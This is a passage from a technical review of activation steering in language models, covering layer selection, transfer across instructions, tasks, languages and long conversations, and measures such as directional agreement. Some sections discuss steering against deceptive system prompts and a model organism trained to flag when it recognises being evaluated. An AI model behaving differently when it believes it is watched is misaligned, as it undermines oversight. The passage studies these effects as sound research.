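Finding a prompt's best layer requires trying every layer and knowing which answer shows the behaviour. Picking the highest of many results also produces a gain even when no predictor could learn which layer to pick. Suppose that all 32 layers have the same average steerability, 1.26, and that each prompt's slopes vary around it independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.33. The highest of 32 such values is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best layer for each prompt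 would raise steerability by about 0.69, or 55%.

This calculation shows that a gain as large as the one on Llama can arise without any learnable pattern. It doesn't show that the Llama gain is an accident, because real layers differ in their averages and neighbouring layers give similar results. The logit difference has no sampling noise, so a prompt's best layer really is best for that exact wording, but which layer is best may depend on details such as the order of the options.

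Nelwan and Wicaksono tried to check for prompt-specific information by steering prompts at layers borrowed from another prompt with the same correct answer. Each prompt's own best layers did better in all 12 settings tested. This result was almost guaranteed, because they had picked those layers as the best of every possible set on that same prompt. A predictor's performance on new prompts is better evidence.

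### Choosing a layer or guessing the answer

Nelwan and Wicaksono's other experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from knowing which answer the steering should favour. They steered three layers at a time on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. One method predicted a ranking of layers for each prompt from its embedding, much as Where to Steer does. Another used only two fixed sets of layers, one for prompts where a classifier predicted that "Yes" shows the trait and one for prompts where it predicted that "No" does.

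The table gives the average rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the trait. The average is across all six traits at α = 1 and excludes prompts where that probability was already at least 99%.

| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Predicted for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
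| Best for each prompt | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Averaged across traits, the predicted rankings achieved 93% of the best possible rise on Llama and 66% on Aya. But two fixed sets did as well on Llama and clearly better on Aya, though the Aya results are less certain because each trait had only 8 to 32 such prompts.

This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends on whether the wanted answer is Yes or No. If some layers favour "Yes" and others favour "No", a method that detects the wanted answer can choose a suitable layer from that alone. Where to Steer may benefit from the same shortcut, since its embeddings include the question and the answer options, and Gadgil and colleagues made no comparison that would rule it out.

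The shortcut has little practical value. The classifier's prediction was wrong on only 3.4% of test evaluations, so on a yes-or-no question a user could take the predicted answer and skip the steering. A written answer has no single "Yes" or "No" for the classifier to predict.

### Changed prompts, written answers and a larger model

Gadgil and colleagues also tested prompts with a sentence for or against the behaviour added to the system message or the user's prompt. Predicted layers still outperformed the fixed layer, without retraining the networks. Each cell gives mean steerability with CAA, first at the fixed layer and then at the predicted one.

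| Added sentence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| System message, for | 1.422 → 1.821 | 1.427 → 1.685 |
| System message, against | 1.503 → 1.902 | 1.143 → 1.472 |
| User's prompt, for | 1.140 → 1.674 | 1.295 → 1.454 |
| User's prompt, against | 1.028 → 1.172 | 0.939 → 1.154 |

For a few behaviours on Qwen, such as openness when the user's prompt argued against it, the average slope was negative at the fixed layer and positive at the predicted layers. Even at the predicted layers, 17% to 29% of prompts had no positive slope, depending on the model and the added sentence.

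The tests on open-ended text are less convincing. Gadgil and colleagues used TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions and PKU-SafeRLHF questions about safety. They measured how much steering raised the log probability of a good answer from the dataset relative to a bad one, summed over all the tokens. They did not score whether the model's own answers became more truthful or safer.

By this measure, choosing the layer raised the average safety slope on Llama from −0.045 to 0.857, but the share of prompts with a positive slope rose only from 48% to 56%. On Qwen, the slope rose from 5.0 to 6.0 and the share from 67% to 69%. For truthfulness, the paper reports the same slopes for both models, 0.715 and 0.830, which looks like a copying error. The networks picked the labelled best layer for about 45% of the truthfulness questions and 40% of the safety questions. GPT-5.5 judged the text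 that the models wrote at α = 1 to be as fluent and coherent as unsteered text.

The gains were largest on Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers. At a fixed layer, CAA hardly worked on the multiple-choice questions, with a mean steerability of 0.229 and a positive slope on only 52% of prompts. Using predicted layers raised mean steerability to 0.985 and the share of prompts with a positive slope to 78%. On the safety questions, the mean slope rose from 0.195 to 0.814, but the share with a positive slope rose only from 53% to 55%.

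## Changes of instructions, task and conversation length

Developers usually build a steering vector from short, uniform examples and then use it on prompts that look quite different. Those prompts may contain other instructions, ask for another kind of text, or come late in a long conversation, and the vector's effect may not carry over to them. Most of the results so far come from test prompts that closely resembled the training examples.

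### New instructions

Tan and colleagues changed the context by adding a sentence for or against the behaviour to their multiple-choice questions. For the belief that nobody is watching the model, the sentence in favour was "You believe you are not being watched by humans." The added sentence either replaced the default system message, which describes a helpful, honest and concise assistant, or came just before the user's question.

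In two of their four tests, they built the vector on ordinary prompts and used it where the user's message contained a sentence for or against the behaviour. In the other two, the instructions present when they built the vector opposed those present when they used it. For example, they built a vector under a system message favouring the behaviour and used it where the user's message argued against the behaviour.

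Datasets that steered well in the original setting mostly steered well in the changed one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. But average steerability fell after the change, especially on Qwen. The correlation doesn't measure this drop, since it would be 1 even if every dataset lost half its steerability. In a similar test by Gadgil and colleagues, fixed-layer steering was weakest when the user's prompt argued against the behaviour.

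The amount of variation between prompts carried over less well, with correlations of 0.54 on Llama and 0.34 on Qwen. The correlation between the two models' rankings of datasets by ease of steering also fell, from 0.77 to 0.59. Tan and colleagues mostly used dataset averages here, so their results don't show whether the same prompts stay anti-steerable when the instructions change.

To measure how much a vector loses by moving from setting A to setting B, they define relative steerability:

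relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Here s(v, B) is the steerability of the dataset in setting B with vector v. The vector v_A comes from the original setting, and v_B comes from setting B. If the slope in setting B is 0.9 with v_A and 1.2 with v_B, the relative steerability is 0.75.

A ratio near 1 means that a developer would gain little by building a new vector for the new setting. It doesn't mean that steering works, because two vectors with slopes of 0.3 also have a ratio of 1. Tan and colleagues left out cases with a baseline steerability below 0.25, since dividing by a number near zero gives ratios that are mostly noise. They also rescaled each dataset's vectors to the same length, so that a longer vector wouldn't seem to transfer better at the same α.

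### Steering towards behaviour the model rarely shows

Vectors tended to transfer better between settings in which the unsteered model had similar average logit differences. The correlation between the gap in these averages and relative steerability was only −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen, so the gap accounts for about 7% and 21% of the variation in ranks.

The gap predicts the direction of the vectors much better than it predicts their effect. Its correlation with the cosine similarity between vectors from the two settings was −0.63 on Llama and −0.86 on Qwen. So an instruction that changes the model's behaviour a lot also tends to change the vector a developer would get from the same questions.

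Tan and colleagues call this pattern problematic because people often steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show. Suppose a developer builds an honesty vector from ordinary prompts, on which the model is mostly honest, and wants it to work when the system message contains instructions to deceive. The model's unsteered behaviour differs most from its behaviour on ordinary prompts in the setting where the developer needs the vector, so one would expect the vector to transfer worst there.

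If the developer knows the deceptive system message in advance, building a new vector under that message may help, but the developer can't do this when users can write any instructions they like. Still, the correlations are weak enough that some vectors should transfer well to very different behaviour. Steering can also work against a hostile instruction. Herbster and colleagues used it to recover much of the honesty that a system prompt had removed from Llama-3.3-70B.

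One of Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets appears to have its instructions swapped. The behaviour is believing that AI is not an existential threat, but the sentence listed as favouring it says AI is very likely to be one. The dataset's results for sentences "for" and "against" the behaviour would therefore be swapped too, though a single dataset would hardly change the correlations.

### New writing tasks

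A vector can also lose its effect when the instructions stay neutral but the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* built vectors for 36 writing styles on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, written with and without each style. It then used the vectors on 125 summarising and 100 email-writing tasks.

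Many styles became much weaker in the new tasks. Second-person narration and the use of headers and sub-headers transferred poorly on both models. A few styles became stronger, including the tweet style, which increased markedly on both models. More styles weakened in the summaries than in the emails. The paper suggests this may be because summaries are usually impersonal, but each task had its own set of styles, which could also explain the difference.

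The paper plots the size of the drop for each style but gives no average. An average would be hard to interpret anyway, because the two settings used different judges and scales. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers to short questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Some of the apparent drop may come from the change of judge.

The way the paper chose layer and strength probably exaggerates the drop too. For each style, it tried up to about 20 combinations on five short questions and kept the one that produced the strongest style while the output stayed coherent. The best of 20 scores would probably fall somewhat even on new questions of the same kind. The paper also used these settings for the summaries and emails, where some vectors might have worked at a different strength.

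### New languages

Changing the language of the prompt mainly damages the quality of the text, as it did with the mean-difference vectors described earlier. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* combines the effects on concept and quality by dividing the gain in the overall score in the other languages by the gain in English. It measures each gain against the unsteered model in the same language, so the ratio accounts for a model that writes worse Korean than English even without steering.

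| Method on Gemma-2-2B-it | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 100% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, one layer | 0.78 | 0.66 | 82% |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 43% |

FLAS, which uses a trained network to move activations towards a concept described in words, failed differently. It lost more than half of its concept gain, although its relevance fell slightly less than in English.

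The change of language also affected prompting, raising its loss of relevance from 0.11 to 0.20 points out of 2. Activation steering still tended to keep less of its overall gain than prompting did across both Gemma models, the larger of which has 9 billion parameters.

### Twenty turns with the same vector

In a conversation, the context changes with every reply. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* steered Qwen3-8B towards five *AxBench* concepts, such as islands or regulatory terms, in 20-turn conversations. It ran 30 conversations per method. After the opening request, the user's messages were a fixed script of follow-up questions that made sense only given the earlier replies.

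The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge rated at least 1 out of 2 for the concept, for fluency, and for both. Each cell gives the average for the first three turns, then for the last three.

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

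CAA kept adding the concept until the end, but the text fell into repetitive loops. With the system prompt, every reply stayed fluent, but the concept appeared less often. CCS, the paper's own method, finished 9 points ahead of the system prompt. Each figure is based on about 90 replies from only 30 conversations, so that lead could easily be due to chance, although CAA's collapse is far too large to be explained that way.

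CAA's collapse may have been worse because the paper chose each strength on the opening reply, where CAA was already producing a good deal of broken text. A strength near the upper end of the success window for a first reply may be too high ten replies later.

The model also kept its attention cache throughout the conversation, so it reused what the attention layers had computed for earlier tokens instead of computing it again. New replies could therefore draw on values that steering had already altered, while the user kept adding the vector to each new token. The repeated text also stayed in the conversation and probably encouraged more repetition. Recomputing the earlier turns without the vector would show how much of the damage came from the stored values and how much from the text.

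### Why another method outlasted the prompt

*DIAL* (2026) reports that steering every token kept its effect better over a ten-turn test than an instruction given once in the prompt. Steering was still weaker than when the same requests were asked on their own, but training on longer contexts reduced this loss.

DIAL doesn't add a fixed vector. A small trained network (20.6 million parameters for Gemma-2-9B) reads the instruction, the current activation and the 16 most recent steered activations. From these it calculates a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ for the current token. It then changes the activation to

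h' = h + max(0, τ − u·h)u

If the activation is already at or past the threshold along u, the second term is zero and the activation doesn't change. Otherwise, it moves just far enough to reach the threshold. DIAL can then partly restore the activation's original length.

In the 20-turn test, as in the other study, the concept faded under the system prompt but not under CAA. The two studies' results conflict on whether the text stays usable, and several differences in design could explain this.

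CAA adds the same vector even when the conversation is already full of the concept, whereas DIAL can stop steering. DIAL is also trained to bring the steered model's next-token probabilities close to those the model gives when prompted with the instruction, weakened or strengthened to various degrees. Those probabilities mostly correspond to fluent text. CAA computes its vector as a mean difference, without any such check on what the model will write.

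A fixed vector doesn't always ruin a long conversation, however. CCS also adds one vector at one layer, using the same code as CAA, and 83% of its late replies were fluent. The gap between the two methods must come from the vector and its strength. CCS removes the part of the mean difference that the target shares with other concepts, so it may add less irrelevant material at every token. Adapting the steering to each token may help, but a better vector can prevent much of the damage without it.

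Developers can also combine steering with an instruction. This can strengthen the requested concept, but the model can still miss details of the instruction. In single-turn tests on Gemma-2-9B, prompting alone gave a concept rating of 1.29 out of 2, and adding DIAL raised it to between 1.35 and 1.69, depending on the setting. But when the prompt asked for a particular word in a particular position, the strongest setting cut the share of instructions followed from 89.5% to 50%.

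### Repetition and drift in other conversations

Herbster and colleagues found that repetition also builds up in a much larger model. They used a system prompt to make Llama-3.3-70B dismissive and steered its activations towards compassion. With constant steering, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. The share rose less with the method that moves activations to a fixed target, and stayed stable with the one that reflects them across a boundary.

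Constant steering kept the activations about equally far along the vector in every turn, so a stronger push in later turns can't explain why repetition grew. The text already in the conversation is a more likely cause. Repetition also depended on the behaviour, staying below 5% with every method when the model was steered against a dishonest system prompt.

Steering can also fade while the text remains readable. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered the values that models express while the user pulled the conversation in some direction. In one condition, CAA shifted the replies from universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) towards power over the first three or four turns, but its effect then drifted back towards zero. Another method's effect reversed completely by the seventh turn, and a third method kept the replies on the side of power throughout. An average over the whole conversation can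 therefore look positive even though the effect has disappeared by the end.

The values also changed over the turns without any steering. Measuring the effect at turn ten therefore requires a comparison with an unsteered conversation of the same length, but the two conversations will have different histories. The difference between their tenth replies combines the vector's direct effect on that reply with the effects of the nine earlier steered replies. That is the right comparison for a developer who plans to steer from the start. To isolate the direct effect, the developer would have to give both runs the same history and steer only the tenth reply in one of them.

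### Evaluations and agentic tasks

Developers usually test a vector on benchmark questions and then use it in real conversations. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compare these two settings in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises that someone is evaluating it. They then steered the model with the mean difference between prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use.

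They chose the layers and strengths on two datasets and used the same settings on 14. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign on five of them. HarmBench contains harmful requests, IFEval instructions that a program can check, BBH reasoning problems, and WildChat real users' conversations with a chatbot.

| Dataset | No steering | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards ordinary use | System prompt says it is an evaluation |
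|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 94.3 |
| IFEval | 2.8 | 17.2 | 1.3 | 51.4 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| BBH | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 99.9 |

The vector raised the rate at which the model prints the sign by 36 percentage points on HarmBench but by only 23 on real conversations from WildChat, so a developer who had tested it only on HarmBench would have expected too large a rise. The different starting rates don't fully explain the gap, because the log odds also rose more on HarmBench (2.6) than on WildChat (1.2). Some of the remaining gap may come from the mix of prompts, since the rate barely changes on prompts where the model already prints the sign almost always or almost never.

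That may be what happened on BBH, where steering towards evaluation had no effect. The opening word of a BBH prompt almost determines whether the model prints the sign, so many of these prompts probably have rates near 0% or 100%. On MMLU the rate had no room to rise.

The system prompt usually had a stronger effect than the vector. A system prompt telling the model it was not in an evaluation cut the rate to below 1% on every dataset in the steering test, including MMLU, where the rate was still 91% with the vector.

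System prompts hardly worked on the two sets of agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools to pursue a goal. Even when the system prompt described the task as an evaluation, the model printed the sign in only 6.3% of cases on one set and 0.4% on the other. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' format, which differs a lot from that of the training prompts. They left these tasks out of their steering test, so it is unclear whether a vector built from chat prompts would work better on them than a system prompt. Most of the other tests of changed context also used chat or multiple-choice prompts, on models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

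## Whether one direction represents the concept

Developers who use a single steering vector on every prompt rely on three assumptions: that the model represents the concept along one direction in its activations, which is the same for every prompt; that the training examples recover that direction; and that the output layer, which turns the last activation into logits, reads the concept from it. If all three are true, adding the vector should make the concept more likely on any prompt. The vector may still work on average if one of them is false, but there is then no reason to expect it to work on every prompt.

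### One direction for every prompt

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some features have roughly such a direction, from a strong version, in which nearly all do. The evidence for the weak version is good. Researchers have found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and moving activations along them changes what the model writes. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false for language models. In some small networks, for example, different distances along one axis stand for different classes. On such an axis, a larger α would produce a different concept instead of more of the same one.

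In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) compared how well one direction fits different concepts. They trained small changes to a model's attention weights. The effect of these changes on the activations can vary with the prompt. For each of the 150 concepts from Fan and colleagues' study, they averaged this effect over prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the average and the CAA vector (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The similarity was higher for broad changes, such as a different language or output format, than for discourse development or the framing of an argument.

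CAA may have found the wrong direction for a concept, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, so a poor match doesn't show that the concept lacks a fixed one. A poor match also doesn't predict that steering will fail. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, concepts of format and wording were the hardest to steer. The two studies group concepts differently, so their results may conflict less than they appear to, but a good fit to one direction is not enough to make a concept easy to steer.

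### Directional agreement and separability

Nobody can look up a concept's true direction in a real model. Researchers can check, however, whether the training examples agree on one. If dᵢ is the activation difference for training pair i and v is the steering vector, directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between them:

agreement = (1/N) Σ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 if every pair differs in the same direction, and is close to 0 if the pairs differ in unrelated directions.

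Separability depends on where the examples lie along v, not on how they are paired. The user projects each activation onto v, which gives one number p per example, and computes

d′ = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √(½ (var(p⁺) + var(p⁻)))

A d′ of 2 means that the positive and negative groups are two standard deviations apart. The following invented concepts have two training pairs each, and each activation has only two numbers.

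| Concept | Negative examples | Positive examples | Differences | Agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (2, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| B | (−2, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 4), (2, −4) | (2, 4), (2, −4) | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| C | (−5, 0), (3, 0) | (−3, 1), (5, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 0.89 | 0.5 |

All three concepts have the same steering vector, v = (2, 0). For concept B, the differences within the two pairs are mostly in the second number, where they cancel out, so v contains only the small part they share. For concept C, the differences agree, but one negative example (at 3) is further along v than one positive example (at −3). An activation's position along v is therefore weak evidence of whether concept C is present.

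### How well the measures predict steering

Braun and colleagues calculated both measures for each of the 36 datasets on which they steered Llama 2. Datasets with higher agreement or separability had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the logit difference by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the format of the training examples, but it still lowered the difference on 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts.

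Disagreement between pairs also makes the vector shorter. Braun divided the average length of the individual pairs' differences by the length of v. If every pair pointed the same way, this ratio would be close to 1. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. The relative spread of the lengths was similar in all the datasets, so Braun attributes the higher ratios to inconsistent directions rather than inconsistent lengths.

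Because Braun keeps v at its natural length, this shortening makes α = 1 a weaker push on datasets whose pairs disagree, which may account for some of their smaller effect. The weaker push is a poor explanation for their larger share of anti-steerable prompts, though, because shrinking a small push normally changes the size of its effect, not the sign.

The relationship holds on newer models too. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured directional agreement and a signal-to-noise ratio on their 38 datasets and six models:

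SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

This ratio counts variation in every direction, whereas d′ counts only variation along v. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the differences, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe them. The table gives Pearson correlations with steerability, where each data point is one dataset at one layer. The first column shows the range over the six models, and the other columns combine the models.

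| Measure | No controls | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Some layers may be bad for both separation and steering, which would produce a correlation even if separation were uninformative about the concept. Controlling for layer rules this out as the main explanation. Controlling for dataset shows that, within one dataset, the layers with better separation also steer better, although the rank correlation for both of the stronger measures is then only 0.56. A correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55% of the variation in steerability.

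The length of v could also inflate these figures, since it appears directly in the signal-to-noise ratio. On the persona datasets, however, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, with one exception among the six models.

To test what the measures track, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction and 20 to 120 other active features. They computed a CAA vector from 400 pairs and compared it with the true direction. Across 6,000 runs, the cosine similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.90 with directional agreement. This is good evidence that the measures reflect how well the examples recover a direction. It isn't evidence that real concepts have a direction, because they built one into the artificial concept.

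### Examples that agree on the wrong thing

Examples can also agree for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Braun and colleagues left the answer letter out of three of their seven training formats. In those three, they used an instruction for or against the behaviour, worked examples, or both, and read the activation at the last token of the prompt.

Steering vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet their average effects were all positive and similar in size, and no format was clearly best. For many pairs of formats, the effects had a correlation above 0.8 across datasets. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that the formats yield different linear approximations of something nonlinear.

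A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is weaker evidence against a single direction than it seems, because both vectors can work through a component they share. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one useful direction, and the rest of one vector is orthogonal to the rest of the other, their cosine similarity with each other is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

High agreement doesn't guarantee better steering. With an instruction and no answer letter, 10 training pairs were enough on most datasets to give a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the final one, compared with about 150 in the ordinary format. But the vectors built with instructions steered no better. All the positive examples contained the same instruction, so its wording probably accounts for part of the agreement. Agreement scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets unless the examples have the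 same format.

Braun also trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative activations, and these separated the two groups with little overlap even on datasets where steering worked badly. He fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured the separation on those same activations. With so many numbers per activation, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, even if the labels are random. The separation is therefore weak evidence that a good direction exists other than the mean difference.

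### Where to read the activations

Whether the examples recover a useful direction also depends on which tokens the developer reads activations from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared different source activations, the activations used to build the vector. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, answering with many emojis or refusing. A judge model counted an answer as successful only if it showed the target and remained readable. The table gives average success rates.

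| Source text | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Request and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for the direction was the last token of the request, which contains no example of the behaviour. At that point the model is about to produce the behaviour, whereas the finished answer records behaviour that has already happened. Ye and colleagues argue that averaging activations over a request and its answer still works fairly well because, halfway through an emoji-filled answer, the model is also about to write more emojis.

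They tested this explanation on 16 tasks where the behaviour ends as soon as it appears. For example, when asked for the opposite of "big", the model writes "small" and has nothing left to continue. On these tasks, vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer.

They also took the direction found just before the behaviour and removed it from the vectors averaged over request and answer. Success fell from 0.52 to 0.31 on Gemma-2-9B, from 0.53 to 0.33 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.23 to 0.15 on Llama-3.1-8B. These drops fit the explanation but are weaker evidence than the word tasks, since any two vectors that work probably have something in common.

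Even the activation just before the behaviour contains a lot of unrelated information, such as the topic of the question and the chat formatting. Ye and colleagues remove this by rerunning the final question and the start of its answer without the instruction and examples that prompted the behaviour, then subtracting the resulting activation from the original. The table compares this method, called tail subtraction, with two ordinary ways of averaging activations.

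| Model | Positive examples only | Positive minus negative | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Within each row, the model, the targets and the way of adding the vector are the same. A better vector succeeded with the same targets, so many of the failures in the first two columns must come from a badly estimated vector. All the rates are biased upward because each is the best result over a grid of layers and strengths. In a separate check that chose these settings on other questions, the vector from the last token of the request still did better than the vector averaged over the answer.

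These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment on seven formats, where reading the activation before the answer brought no advantage. In that experiment, the behaviour was a single letter, and every vector used the same layer and α = 1. Braun also suspects that his test questions favoured vectors trained with the answer letter. Ye and colleagues instead scored written answers and used the best layer and strength for each source. They note that Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion from a small set of persona traits. The evidence for reading activations before the behaviour is therefore strongest for written answers, but the question is not yet settled even for those.

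### Whether the output layer reads the direction

A model may represent a concept clearly in a form that its output layer doesn't read. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests for this with the logit lens, a technique that skips the remaining layers and applies the output layer directly to an earlier activation. Linear accessibility at a layer is the share of prompts on which this gives the correct next token the highest logit:

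A(ℓ) = (number of prompts where the top token at layer ℓ is correct) / N

If the correct token ranks first at layer 22 for 30 of 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of", accessibility at that layer is 0.30. Calculating this requires no training or steering.

Accessibility should predict whether steering works if the output layer responds to the activation and the steering vector v roughly separately, as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model. In that case, steering works if the output layer maps v to a high score for the target token.

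Billa first compared layers within a concept. He asked Gemma-2-2B five kinds of question, including arithmetic and geography, and measured how much steering raised the probability of a chosen answer. Across the 26 layers, the rank correlation between accessibility and this effect was between 0.72 and 0.87. But both tend to rise with depth, and after controlling for depth, the correlation was 0.51 for all five kinds combined and no longer statistically clear for geography alone.

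He then compared 24 concepts that each have two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, using similar templates and numbers of prompts. The rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Many of these concepts had almost no accessibility and almost no effect, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, based on only 9 to 14 concepts per model. When the concepts also differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18. Developers usually want to compare concepts that differ in these ways, so they shouldn't expect a correlation near 0.9.

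A steering vector can fail even when the concept is accessible, as happened with odd and even numbers on Gemma-2-2B. Accessibility reached 0.27, but steering raised the probability of the target word, "odd", by less than 0.01. When Billa applied the output layer to the steering vector, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd". The output layer could decode the concept on a fair share of prompts, but the mean difference did not point in the direction that layer uses.

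Steering can also fail when a classifier can find the concept. In Billa's experiments, a trained classifier recognised the target answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. He tested the classifier on activations it hadn't seen, so its accuracy is better evidence than the separation described earlier.

The output layer doesn't have to read the vector directly, though, because later layers can first turn it into something the output layer can read. These layers are non-linear, so they may do this differently for different prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, accessibility was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of question, and steering at the middle layer did almost nothing. But the best layer for CAA on Llama 2 7B was around 13 of 32, and in Billa's test on refusal, steering worked from the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B onwards. Low accessibility is therefore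 a useful warning when the answer is a single factual token, but weak evidence that a behaviour such as sycophancy can't be steered.

### Good datasets and bad prompts

The main objection to all these measures is that they rank datasets or concepts rather than individual prompts. Directional agreement, separability and accessibility each give one number for a whole set of examples at one layer, so every prompt in that set gets the same prediction. Even if a measure correctly predicts that a vector will backfire on a third of a dataset, a developer can't use it to tell which prompts to leave unsteered.

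A relationship that holds across datasets can disappear or reverse within individual datasets. In this invented example, two vectors are tested on two prompts from each of two datasets.

| | Effect of vector 1 | Effect of vector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset X, prompt 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dataset X, prompt 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dataset Y, prompt 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dataset Y, prompt 2 | −1 | 1 |

Both vectors have a mean effect of 2 on dataset X and 0 on dataset Y, so dataset X is easier to steer with either vector. Within each dataset, the prompt that is easier to steer with one vector is harder to steer with the other. Across all four prompts, the correlation between the two vectors' effects is zero.

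Braun found a milder version of this pattern. The same datasets were mostly easy to steer whichever training format the vectors came from, but the correlations between the vectors' effects on single prompts were much more mixed. Many were negative for the format with five worked examples and nothing else. How the model represents a behaviour may explain why a whole dataset is hard to steer, but it can't fully explain why steering a single prompt fails with one vector and works with another built from the same questions.

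Billa classified individual prompts on which steering failed to make the target the top token. In the three groups of questions he analysed, 30% to 90% of the failures had activations that pointed away from the steering vector. He suggests that the model doesn't represent the concept on these prompts. But prompts that need steering are likely to have such activations anyway, so the finding is of little use for predicting failure without knowing how often steering succeeds on similar prompts. Another 10% to 35% of the failures looked the same as successes on all five features he measured.

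Directional agreement can also be measured for a single prompt. Before steering on a new multiple-choice question, a developer can append each answer in turn, compute the activation difference and take its cosine similarity with v. A negative value would suggest that v points the wrong way for that question. Braun calculated these similarities for training pairs and compared their averages between datasets, so his results don't show whether this test would work. The test also requires knowing which answer shows the behaviour. An open-ended prompt has no such pair of answers, so a prediction has to be based on other features of the prompt or of the model's activations.

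## How the later layers respond to the same vector

Even a steering vector that points exactly along a concept's direction can help on one prompt and backfire on another. The vector changes the activation by the same amount on both prompts, but the later layers are non-linear, so their response depends on what else the activation contains.

### The slope at each prompt's own activation

Let m(h) be the behaviour score as a function of the activation h at the steered layer, with the rest of the prompt fixed. The gradient g lists how fast m rises as each number in h increases. For small α,

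effect ≈ α (v · g)

The steering vector v is the same for every prompt, but g depends on the prompt's activation. In this invented example, each activation has two numbers and v = (1, 0).

| | Gradient g | v · g | Effect at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1, 0.2) | 1 | +0.5 |
| Prompt B | (−0.3, 1) | −0.3 | −0.15 |

Adding the same vector raises the score on prompt A and lowers it on prompt B. Adding the vector (0, 1) instead would raise it on both. This could be one reason Becker and colleagues sometimes had more success with a vector made for a different behaviour.

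Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, split the gradient into two parts:

g = Jᵀβ

The Jacobian J records how each number in the final activation changes with each number in h. The vector β is the direction in the final activation that raises the score. For a two-option question, β is the output layer's weights for the wanted answer minus its weights for the other.

A change in either part can reverse the effect. Even if J stays the same, moving the wanted answer from (A) to (B) changes the sign of β, which could produce the answer-label bias that Tan and colleagues found.

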